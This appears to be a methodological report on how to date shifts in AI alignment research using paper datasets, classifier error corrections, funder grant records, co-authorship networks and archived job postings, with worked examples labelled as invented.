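Kirchner and colleagues used all of these methods except the keyword search, and their dataset is the closest thing to a general record of alignment research up to early 2022. Besides the forum posts and arXiv papers, it contains 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 papers published outside arXiv and 23 books. For comparison, they added about 28,000 LessWrong posts and 1,000 arXiv papers on quantum physics. They based their main analysis only on the Alignment Forum and arXiv, where much of the published research was available in a consistent format.

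To sort these articles, they used SPECTER, a language model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. They then used k-means clustering, which divides the articles into a chosen number of groups so that each article is as close as possible to the centre of its group. They named the five groups afterwards, based on the most prolific authors and most common words in each.

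| Cluster | What it covers | Articles | Main venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum |
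| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and acting on them | 670 | Alignment Forum |

The sizes in the table add up to 3,201, but the two sources contain only 2,845 articles. The public dataset is therefore a better starting point for calculating shares than these totals.

The split between theory on the forum and applied work on arXiv is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Many forum posts have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead. These openings don't read like the abstracts of machine learning papers even when the subject is the same, so a model that compares texts could partly be separating the two styles. On their map, posts and papers tend to occupy different areas, though with a smooth transition between them.

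The map also supports the usual story about the field's origins, since the oldest articles are concentrated in the foundations cluster and later ones spread out from there. Kirchner and colleagues plotted each cluster's share by year, which is almost exactly the series needed to date shifts in the field's focus. However, that series depends on the arXiv collection, which appeared to show a collapse after 2019.

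The collection began with a bibliography that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published in 2020. Kirchner and colleagues added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading. A list like this is most complete for the years before its compilers stopped work, and the invented numbers below show how this can make growth look like decline.

| Year | Alignment papers on arXiv | Fraction on the list | Papers counted |
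|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 2019 | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| 2020 | 220 | 40% | 88 |
| 2021 | 300 | 20% | 60 |

The number of papers triples, peaks in 2019 and then halves. The decline looked suspicious because the number of forum posts kept rising strongly and the fall began at about the time the original list ended. The missing papers matter even more for dating shifts in focus than for measuring growth. Most of the papers on arXiv were applied, so most of the missing ones probably were too. The share of foundations work after 2019 would then look too high, and the turn to deep learning would look too late.

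Kirchner and colleagues tested their suspicion by training a classifier on 80% of the arXiv papers to tell alignment papers from the papers cited in them. On the remaining 20%, its AUC was 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen alignment paper scores higher than a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. (Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation 1.) They then scored every paper in cs.AI and counted those above 75% as alignment research, a threshold they chose after looking at how forum posts scored and reading some of the papers. When they counted papers this way, the collapse disappeared.

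This is good evidence that the collapse came from the list, but weaker evidence that the number of papers grew as fast as the number of forum posts. The classifier accepted 4,621 papers from cs.AI, more than six times the number in the original collection, and some of those must be errors. If it wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary papers, and cs.AI grows from 2,000 to 20,000 papers a year, the number of false matches grows from about 100 to about 1,000. The curve would then rise steeply even if alignment research did not grow. Kirchner and colleagues checked that the classifier rejected papers on quantum physics, but those are much easier to reject than papers on topics such as reinforcement learning for robots.

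Two other features of the method would affect the answer to the running question. They searched only cs.AI, where most alignment papers in their collection appeared, so they could have missed language-model papers listed only in cs.CL. The training examples came mostly from a list with fewer entries after 2020, so the classifier may be worse at recognising subjects that became common later.

### Conference papers sorted by a language model

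Large language models have made it possible to sort papers from written instructions, with no training examples. The largest such study of AI safety, from 2026, covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. That is 55,794 papers. A language model called DeepSeek V4 Flash read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

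- AI safety, meaning risks from advanced systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored on a seven-point scale how central safety was to the paper.

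Conference proceedings avoid several of arXiv's problems. The list of accepted papers is complete, so there is no seed list to go out of date, and the denominator is clear. Peer review also keeps out most low-effort papers. But the study leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and its last year doesn't include NeurIPS. The researchers also admit that the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes is fuzzy. A paper on why language models make things up could plausibly belong to safety or to truthfulness, so the share of safety papers depends on how the instructions resolve such cases.

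Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is a real change in what conferences accept, although the earlier ranking rests on only 105 safety papers across three years and many subjects. Both subjects concern trained networks, so the shift between them came after the field's turn to deep learning, or was at least separate from it, and can't be used to date that turn. Agent foundations accounts for 27 of the 2,328 papers. Theorists rarely published at these conferences, and the data starts in 2019, so a decline in agent foundations papers would barely show.

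The model may also have classified old papers by today's definition of safety research, which it presumably learned because it was built years after 2019. It could classify a 2019 paper as safety research even if its authors saw it as ordinary work on robustness, because the subject later became part of the field. Volunteers on LessWrong could similarly tag forerunners in hindsight.

### Correcting for a classifier's errors

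A classifier misses some papers on the subject and accepts others that are not on it. Its sensitivity is the fraction of papers on the subject that it accepts. Its specificity is the fraction of all other papers that it rejects. The observed share adds the papers it rightly accepts to those it wrongly accepts:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

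true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 labels 4% of papers as on the subject, the true share is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. In a collection of 10,000 papers, about 256 are on the subject, and the classifier accepts 205 of them. It also accepts 2% of the other 9,744, or 195 papers, so nearly half of the 400 papers it accepts are off the subject.

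When a subject is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. In the same example, the true share would be 3.8% with a specificity of 0.99 and 1.3% with 0.97. Changing the sensitivity to 0.70 or 0.90 only changes the answer to 2.9% or 2.3%. If the observed share is smaller than the rate of false matches, the formula gives a negative number, and the subject's share can't be distinguished from zero.

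This allows a rough check on the conference study, whose write-up gives no error rates. In 2019 the model put only 0.3% of papers in the safety class, so it can't have wrongly accepted much more than 0.3% of the others. If its false-match rate was the same in 2026, false matches explain at most about 0.3 percentage points of that year's 8.3%. The rate may have grown, though, because there were far more borderline papers about language models in 2026 than in 2019.

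To find the error rates, someone has to read a sample of papers and label them by hand. A simple random sample works badly for rare subjects. If 2.6% of papers are on a subject, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 26 of them, and an estimate of sensitivity from 26 papers has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Sampling the accepted and rejected papers separately and weighting the results by the size of each group is more efficient. The rejected papers need the larger sample because even a small fraction of misses among thousands of them can add up to many papers.

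One set of error rates for the whole period isn't enough to date a shift. Suppose a classifier makes no false matches, but its sensitivity improves over five years because the field's vocabulary grows closer to the examples or instructions it was given. If the onset is defined as the first year in which the share exceeds 5%, correcting every year's share with the same sensitivity could give the wrong year.

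| Year | True share | Sensitivity | Observed share | Corrected with the average sensitivity (0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.40 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.45 | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.50 | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.70 | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.90 | 9.0% | 15.3% |

The true onset is Year 2. The observed series puts it in Year 4, and correcting every year with the average sensitivity puts it in Year 3. Only dividing each year's observed share by that year's sensitivity gives the right date. Changing sensitivity can also make a shift appear when none occurred. If the true share stayed at 6% while sensitivity rose from 0.50 to 0.90, the observed share would climb from 3.0% to 5.4% and cross the threshold.

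The hand-labelled sample should therefore cover each year, or at least the years on either side of the suspected onset. If there are too few papers to measure sensitivity every year, the analyst can group years into an early and a late period and check whether sensitivity differs between them. The same classifier also has to process the whole series. Replacing a language model with a newer version halfway through, without rerunning the earlier years, changes the error rates at that point, which can look like a shift in the field.

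## Reading the grants of Open Philanthropy and other funders

A funder's grants are far fewer than the papers on arXiv. In 2022 an EA Forum user found 107 grants on AI risk in Open Philanthropy's database, few enough for one person to read them all and avoid a classifier's errors. A grant also comes before most of the work it pays for. But one funder supplies most of the money, and it has changed both its labels and its rules for publishing grants.

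### Joining the databases and matching the labels

Until November 2025, Open Philanthropy kept a central grants database that anyone could download. DataHub's copy, *Open Philanthropy Grants*, has five columns: title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. The description of the work and the number of years the money has to last appear only on each grant's own page.

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its programmes became funds. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), each fund now has its own set of grants instead of a shared database. An analyst has to download and combine every fund's list, then remove duplicates. Scripts written for an older layout can fail without warning. A website that combines several funders' data once showed no Coefficient Giving grants dated after September, although the farm animal welfare fund's page listed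 newer ones.

The AI label changed as well, from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab — AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks* lists a $200,000 grant under the new label, but the grant's description still places it in the old focus area. An analyst should count the two labels as one, as with the EA Forum's "AI risk" and "AI safety" tags.

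The wording of a label can affect how many grants a search finds. The EA Forum user found only three grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in the downloaded file but 107 on the website, and trusted the website. One copy of the file lists a 2015 grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", so the search may have missed grants filed under the longer label.

Funders can also file AI safety grants under labels that don't mention AI. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy supported the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which trains people in machine learning engineering for technical alignment work. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", at about $1,037,061. Good Ventures' parallel database lists it under "Global Catastrophic Risks", at $1,000,000. The safest approach is to list every label the funder has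 used, match them all to a single set of subjects, and also read the grant descriptions under the general labels.

### Coding each grant by subject

Some descriptions are easy to code. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* describes $1.7 million over two years for a test of how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. General support grants are harder to code because the recipient can spend the money on any of its work. One rule is to code these grants by what the recipient was mainly working on at the time. For MIRI in late 2017 that would be theory, despite the machine learning agenda it had announced the year before. It is worth calculating the series both with and without general support.

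In October 2024, an outside analyst categorized the funder's technical safety grants for that year. They totaled $28 million, of which about $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Part of that share may reflect the funder's own choice. For example, the Center for Open Science grant came from a request for proposals for benchmarks of how language-model agents handle consequential real-world tasks.

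The total also depends on when the analyst adds up the grants and what counts as technical safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, six times the figure from October 2024. Some of the difference comes from including security and fieldbuilding, and more probably comes from grants that the funder awarded or published after October.

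Recent grants are harder to code. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that staff wrote a short summary page for most grants only from 2012 to mid-2025. For a later grant, the analyst may have little more than the title, recipient and amount. The loss of the summaries could therefore cause a jump in a subject's share in 2025. To check, the analyst can recode a sample of older grants from their titles alone and see which subjects lose the most grants.

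### What the funder leaves out or groups together

The databases contain the vast majority of grants, according to Coefficient Giving. The exceptions are grants whose publication could endanger recipients, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. These are more likely to be policy grants than grants for laboratory experiments, so the published record probably overstates technical research's share of grants slightly. The omissions should distort a comparison between theory and deep learning less.

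Most entries appear within a few months of the award. Before its renaming, Open Philanthropy's policy was for communications staff to draft each page and the grant's investigator to approve it. Some grantees asked for a delay so they could announce their projects first, and sometimes there was a backlog. The publication date therefore depends partly on how busy the communications staff were. The award date is better for dating a shift, although the decision came somewhat earlier.

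Open Philanthropy sometimes publishes several similar grants as one entry, as it did with fellowships for university organisers. If it lists 40 fellowships of $25,000 each as one entry, the dollar total is still $1 million, but the analyst counts one grant instead of 40. Pooled funds can also lower the count. Open Philanthropy listed a $20 million contribution to the Lead Exposure Action Fund as a single grant, and the fund listed the grants it then made on its own website.

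In 2023 the funder also stopped naming most individual recipients and removed names from some of its older pages. Counting all unnamed people as one recipient makes the number of recipients fall, while counting every unnamed grant as a new recipient makes it rise. It is safer to count only organisations in every year.

### Grants, dollars and recipients

The same year can look very different depending on whether you count grants, dollars or distinct recipients. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compiles figures for 2025, many of them best guesses from public information.

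| Funder | Dollars | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Manifund, an open platform that funds many small projects, made 41% of these grants with about 1% of the money. Coefficient Giving made 39% of them with 89% of the money. A subject popular with independent researchers would therefore account for many of the grants but very little of the money. Some money also passes from one funder to another, so an analyst who adds up spending across funders has to remove those transfers to avoid counting the same money twice.

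Counting recipients keeps an organisation with many renewals from dominating the series, but the recipient on record isn't always the group doing the work. In early 2025 Good Ventures listed two grants for the InterACT Lab, one of $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, and one of $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. A count of recipients would include this lab twice, but would count a university with five funded labs only once.

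Dollar totals are the most easily distorted of the three measures because one award can outweigh all the others. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). The same month it gave $1,995,425 to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). In October it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). OpenAI's grant made up 84% of the money in these three awards.

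Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its March 2017 grant to OpenAI to come from a partnership, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. It did not explain the grant as a turn to deep learning, and it noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. An analyst could reasonably code the grant as deep learning, as governance, or as outside safety research altogether, and that choice would largely decide which subject led in 2017.

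The MIRI grant is nearly as awkward. It was seven and a half times the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2016, when it expressed "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda. So funding for the best-known centre of agent foundations rose sharply in the same year as the OpenAI grant.

One remedy is to cap each grant. A cap of $5 million lowers OpenAI's share of the three grants' total from 84% to 47%. Another is to spread each award over its term. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records the full $30 million in March 2017. The table, in millions of dollars, compares recording awards in full this way with spreading the two three-year awards evenly by month, from the month of the award.

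| Year | OpenAI, full amount at award | OpenAI, spread | MIRI, full amount at award | MIRI, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30.00 | 8.33 | 3.75 | 0.31 |
| 2018 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2019 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.94 |

Spreading each grant over its term removes the spike in 2017, but it also makes sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a funder spends the same amount each year on three-year grants and in Year 4 switches all new grants from theory to deep learning. If we count each grant in full in the year it is awarded, deep learning's share goes from 0% to 100% in Year 4. If we spread each grant over three years, the share is 33% in Year 4, 67% in Year 5 and 100% in Year 6, so a rule that requires deep learning to exceed half of funding would date the shift a year late. Counting grants in full at the award date is better for dating the funder's decision,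 and spreading them is better for estimating how much funded work was under way.

### A forecast from seven years of data

The EA Forum user who counted 107 grants in 2022 also fitted straight lines to them. In 2020 dollars, he found that the annual total rose by about $9.3 million a year from 2015 to 2021. The line accounted for 42% of the variation between years (R² = 0.42). The p-value was 0.11, so if there were no trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would turn up about 11% of the time.

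Seven yearly totals are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and its 95% range runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million. The OpenAI award lowers the slope by about $1.1 million a year because it adds $30 million to a year just before the middle of the period. The size of individual grants had no clear trend, and the date explained only 0.4% of the variation.

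Extending the line forward gave about $105 million for 2025. The *Bulletin*'s estimate for that year is nearly four times as high, and Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Part of this rise comes from growth in the funder as a whole. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports total giving of over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50%. If that total and the AI figures use the same accounting, the share of the funder's giving that went to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from roughly 25% in 2024 to roughly 35% in 2025. That is an increase of only about two fifths in share, compared with a doubling in dollars.

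### Right truncation

The most recent figures in a grant series are usually too low because some grants have not yet reached the database. This effect, called right truncation, is easy to mistake for a loss of interest.

The public database of EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds for donors, is a clear example of how late entries can distort a trend. In December 2023 an EA Forum user plotted the database and found a marked drop in grants that year. It listed no 2023 grants from the global health fund and only $4.8 million for 2022, against $10 million for 2021, an apparent fall of 52% in 2022. After an update, it showed $11 million for 2022, a rise of 10%, and $3.4 million for 2023. More than half of the 2022 money had been missing almost a year after that year ended. When EA Funds launched the database, its staff had expected to add most entries soon after paying the grants.

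An analyst can measure the delay by saving a copy of the database every quarter and noting when each grant first appears. If 40% of a quarter's grants typically appear within three months of its end, and the latest quarter has 12 grants at that point, the likely total is 12 / 0.40, or 30. A single copy makes the average delay look too short, even if it gives publication dates, because it is missing the recent grants that are slowest to appear. Without earlier copies, it is best to leave out at least the last year of grants, and the EA Funds case suggests that a year may be too little.

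Right truncation affects shares only if grants for some subjects take longer to appear than grants for others. Suppose a funder makes ten grants for theory and ten for experiments. By the time of the download, eight of the theory grants have appeared but only four of the experimental ones, because their recipients wanted to announce their projects first. Theory's share is then 67% instead of 50%.

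A funder that speeds up can cause the opposite error. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and now usually needs only one person's approval besides the main investigator's. It approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. If proposals arrive at a steady rate and a funder cuts its investigations from six months to one, it makes 17 months' worth of decisions in the year of the change, 42% more than usual.

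### How soon papers follow a grant

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, followed US federal grants through the papers that acknowledge them. The paper is mainly about the use of language models in proposals, but a supplementary analysis of older grants found that the number of papers per grant rises quickly at first and typically peaks two to four years after the grant starts. The pattern was much the same for grants that began in 2011, 2015 and 2020.

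For grants that began in 2011, the counts cover 14 years of papers. About half of the grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) produced at least half of their papers within two years, and about 35% did so within one year. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, about a third did so within two years and about a quarter within one.

If AI safety grants followed the same pattern, papers funded by a grantmaker that turned to deep learning in 2017 would peak around 2019 to 2021. The lag may well be shorter, because machine learning researchers post preprints quickly. Qian and colleagues kept only the published version when a paper also had a preprint, which delays some of their dates. Papers that appear within a year of a grant may also report work that was under way before the money arrived. This is especially likely when the grant is general support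 for an existing organisation, so the date of such a grant is weak evidence of when the research began. Showing that grants on a subject come before the papers takes a separate test.

### The field's attention or the funder's strategy

The best argument for using grants to date shifts in the field's attention is that Coefficient Giving provides so much of the money. When it decides to support a subject, people can take jobs in it and the field's output follows. The funder also listens to researchers. OpenAI initiated discussions about funding in 2017, and two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder. MIRI thanked both in its 2016 announcement, so the funder was hearing from some of the people who influenced MIRI's turn towards machine learning.

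The series seems better read as one funder's strategy. According to the *Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research instead of through applications. It says staff time is the main limit on its growth, so grants on a subject may rise because it has hired someone who knows that subject. Its reasons for the increase in 2026 include that it believes powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had expected and that it wants to prepare the field for other donors' money. Any of these could raise the total without researchers changing subject.

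Funders are not independent of one another, so comparing several of them is an imperfect test. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, gets its first money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funders also change their remits. EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund, which for now will support work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where it overlaps with AI. In a series that joins the two funds, AI's share would jump because of the new remit.

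A shift toward deep learning in Coefficient Giving's grants is good evidence of when that funder changed its priorities. It is also evidence about the field if funders with separate money and staff shifted at about the same time, or if the funder was choosing among unsolicited applications and the mix of applications had changed too. Outsiders can rarely check the applications, because grant databases list only the successful ones.

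## Using co-authorship and hiring records

Grant databases rarely name the people who did the funded work, but papers list their authors and job advertisements describe the researchers an organisation wants to hire. Co-authorship can show when two groups of researchers began to work together, and hiring records can show when an organisation committed itself to a new kind of work.

### Building a yearly co-authorship network

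In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a link joins two researchers who wrote a paper together. To date a merger between two groups, an analyst draws a separate network for each year, because a single network that keeps every past link can only become more connected, and almost any two groups will eventually seem to merge.

This example uses six invented researchers. Before Year 1, Ana, Ben and Cal published on theory, and Dee, Eli and Fay published on neural networks.

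| Year | Papers, by authors' initials | Links | Links between the groups | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC, DEF | 6 | 0 (0%) | 100% |
| 2 | AB, BC, CD, DEF | 6 | 1 (17%) | 43% |
| 3 | AD, BE, DE, BCF | 6 | 4 (67%) | 43% |

The first joint paper appears in Year 2, when Cal writes with Dee. In Year 3, the share of co-author links that cross between the groups passes half, reaching 67%. Six people form 15 possible pairs, nine of which cross between the groups, so if people chose co-authors at random, about 60% of links would be cross-group. The Year 3 share is slightly above that, so the two groups have effectively merged by then.

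Clustering measures how tightly knit the teams are. It is the fraction of cases in which two of a person's co-authors have also written together. In Year 2 this is true in three of seven cases, or 43%. Clustering often falls when groups begin to mix, but it also falls for other reasons. If the theorists had written one paper together in Year 2, as they did in Year 1, instead of two papers in pairs, it would have been 60%.

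None of these measures records what the joint papers are about. Cal and Dee may have written a proof, for example, so the analyst has to code the joint papers by subject before treating the merger as part of a turn to deep learning.

### A network of AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Filtering these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checking the results with a language model, left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by its total keyword matches, so 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. They scored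 each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Without this step the network would have been too sparse to analyse, and the results would have depended on how many one-paper authors each side had. In the remaining network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side.

The 83.1% figure is partly a result of the labelling. An author is pure safety only if all her papers are safety papers, and pure ethics only if all her papers are ethics papers. Because co-authors share at least one paper, a pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author. Every collaboration between the two sides must therefore involve a mixed author whom the calculation assigned to one side. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, so the figure depends heavily on how the calculation assigned them.

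The labels also depend on the links, because a joint paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it and so pushes co-authors towards the same label. Roytburg and Miller found that the real network was significantly more divided than networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random. But shuffling also removes the similarity that joint papers create, so some gap would appear even if researchers chose their collaborators without regard to field. Labelling people by what they published before the period under study, as in the invented network, avoids this problem.

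Their other main finding is that a few people connect the two sides. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with very many others. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the share of paths through the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8%, but the drop was slightly larger with shuffled labels (86.4% to 47.5%), so this result doesn't support their description of the connection as unusually fragile. The better evidence of a divide is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are five or fewer steps apart, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

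The study pools all six years, so it can't show when the divide opened or whether it is closing. A yearly version would need a different rule for one-paper authors. The current rule excludes them, which removes more newcomers from recent years than from early ones, because someone whose first paper appeared in 2025 has had little time to write a second.

### Collaboration in five AI subfields

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* follows co-authorship networks in five-year periods from 2000 to 2024. Among the 1,000 most productive authors in each subfield, clustering fell in all five subfields, reaching 0.32 for general AI and 0.38 for machine learning in 2020–24. This measure of clustering gives more weight to pairs who write together often. The researchers interpret the decline as a shift from closed teams to collaboration between teams. Longer author lists would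 normally increase clustering, because everyone on a paper is linked to everyone else, which makes the decline more striking. However, the top 1,000 authors are a smaller fraction of a larger field in each successive period, which may explain some of the decline.

Collaborations also became more stable over the same years. The study divides the number of co-authors a researcher kept from one period to the next by the number of different co-authors across both periods. In general AI, this ratio rose from at most 0.03 at the start to 0.16 at the end. For someone with ten co-authors in each period, 0.16 means keeping about three of them. If a field's established researchers all moved to a new subject at once, one might expect the ratio to drop as they found new colleagues.

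The study also measures how much individual researchers change subject, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, this is 0 for someone whose mix of subjects stays the same and 1 for someone who changes subject completely. The medians are middling, at 0.25 to 0.30, and the study concludes that researchers mostly keep to their topics. But in base 2, someone who goes from 80% theory and 20% experiments to the reverse scores 0.28, so the conclusion depends on which logarithm the study used, and the formula doesn't specify it. The subjects are also very broad. A theorist who takes up language models could stay within "Artificial Intelligence" throughout and score 0.

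The share of machine learning papers with an industry author fell to 11% in 2020–24, and the study suggests that companies had begun doing more research in-house. But the study identifies industry papers by searching affiliations for company names, so missing affiliations could also explain the fall. Its own list of highly cited papers has no affiliation for BERT, a language model from Google, or for PyTorch, a programming library developed largely at Facebook.

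### Names, long author lists and forum posts

Two researchers with the same name can become one point in the network. If one J. Lee works on logic and another on language models, merging them creates a false link between the fields. The opposite error, splitting a person who publishes as both "J. Lee" and "Jae Lee", removes real links. Databases assign author identifiers, but these contain errors too. Wrongly merged names do the most damage because they look like the well-connected people who connect two groups. In a network the size of Roytburg and Miller's, the most connected 1% is about 46 people, few enough to check by hand.

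Longer author lists add co-authorship links even when people haven't changed whom they work with. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so three authors create three links and five create ten. In general AI, the average rose from 2.5 authors per paper in 2000–04 to 4.5 in 2020–24. A 2022 computer vision paper summarising a competition listed 100 authors, which gives 4,950 links, as many as 825 four-author papers.

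Suppose that in one year, pairs of theorists write ten papers, and a team of four theorists and four experimenters writes one. The team's paper produces 28 co-author links, 16 of them between theorists and experimenters, so 42% of the year's links (16 of 38) are between the two groups. Giving each paper a total weight of one, divided equally among its links, lowers that share to about 5%. This is a fairer description of a year in which ten of the eleven papers had authors from only one group.

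Forum posts are a poor source of early co-authorship data. *Forum update new features Feb 2022* (2022) reports that EA Forum users with at least 100 karma became able to add co-authors themselves in early 2022. A network built from the forum's author fields could therefore show a jump in collaboration that year that came from the new feature. The date may be different for LessWrong, because the two sites' teams can restrict a feature to one site.

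According to the guide to LessWrong's editor, anyone with at least 1 karma can now add co-authors to a post, and the listing is only for display and sharing karma. People who wrote a post together don't have to use it. For early posts, the analyst has to look for phrases such as "written with" in the text and match pseudonyms to the names on papers, which is slow and often impossible. It is simpler to build the co-authorship network from papers and use the forum only for post counts.

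### Which decision each hiring record dates

Suppose that in November 2021 a lab decides to start an interpretability team. It announces the team in January 2022 and advertises a job in March. A researcher accepts the job in July and starts in January 2023, after finishing her PhD. An analyst could date the change to 2021, 2022 or 2023, depending on which event they use.

| Record | What it dates | How it can mislead |
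|---|---|---|
| Team announcement | The organisation's public commitment to a subject | It may come long after the decision, or describe work that never grows |
| Job posting | The decision to spend money on a particular role | The organisation may fill the job late, with someone different, or not at all |
| Accepted offer | The researcher's decision to take up the work | It is rarely public |
| Start date | The beginning of extra research capacity | Profiles often give only a month or a year, and the new hire may have worked on the subject before |

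A job posting is usually the best of these records for dating a shift in an organisation's focus, because it is public and commits money. But organisations can also change direction without hiring. MIRI's 2016 turn to machine learning relied on existing staff, so a count of job postings would not have shown it. MIRI's announcement and its later advertisement for engineers both turned out to be misleading, so a careful analyst would record announcements and postings, then check a year later who was on the team and what they were publishing.

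### Rebuilding old job postings

Organisations take down closed job advertisements, so an analyst has to find most past ones in archived copies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many careers pages. The analyst first lists the organisations active in each year, including those that have since shut down, and then finds every web address their careers pages have used. Many advertisements are on separate recruitment sites, which the archive may have copied less often than the organisations' own pages.

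An archived copy shows that a job was open on a certain day. If a copy from 3 March lacks an advertisement and one from 20 June has it, the organisation posted it during the sixteen weeks between. Any job that opened and closed within those weeks is missing. The archive tends to copy well-known sites more often, so an organisation can seem to advertise more jobs as it becomes famous. To reduce this problem, the analyst can count only the jobs open on two fixed dates each year, using the nearest copy to each date. This misses short-lived advertisements, but at a similar rate every year.

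Job boards cover many organisations, but their editors choose what to list, and their standards can change. Hiring posts on forums keep their original dates and text. The same job may appear on job boards, forums and a professional networking site, sometimes once for each city. Merging entries with the same organisation, the same or a very similar title and overlapping dates removes most of the duplicates. An advertisement that reappears after six months is harder to classify, since the organisation may have failed to fill the job or may want a second person. The following year's team page can help to show which. An advertisement that says the organisation is always looking for strong researchers should go in a separate category, because it doesn't date a hiring decision.

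The next step is to record what each job requires. Required skills, preferred skills, tools and the research task should each have their own column. A role might require experience of training large models, mathematical proof, both, or neither. A company running experiments on language models and an institute testing ideas about idealised agents might both ask for a strong programmer, so the task description would distinguish the two jobs more reliably than the list of skills.

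Two people should code a sample independently, and the analyst should correct their rate of agreement for chance. Suppose each codes 80% of the postings as machine learning engineering and they agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is reasonably good but less impressive than the raw 90% suggests.

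No one appears to have published a systematic series of AI safety job postings. A usable series would need a list of employers for each year and the rule for including them. For each job, it would need the first and last dates the posting was visible, the full text so that others could recode it, and whether anyone took the job. For the running question, the series should start no later than 2014. Only a handful of organisations were hiring then, so the early shares would be unstable.

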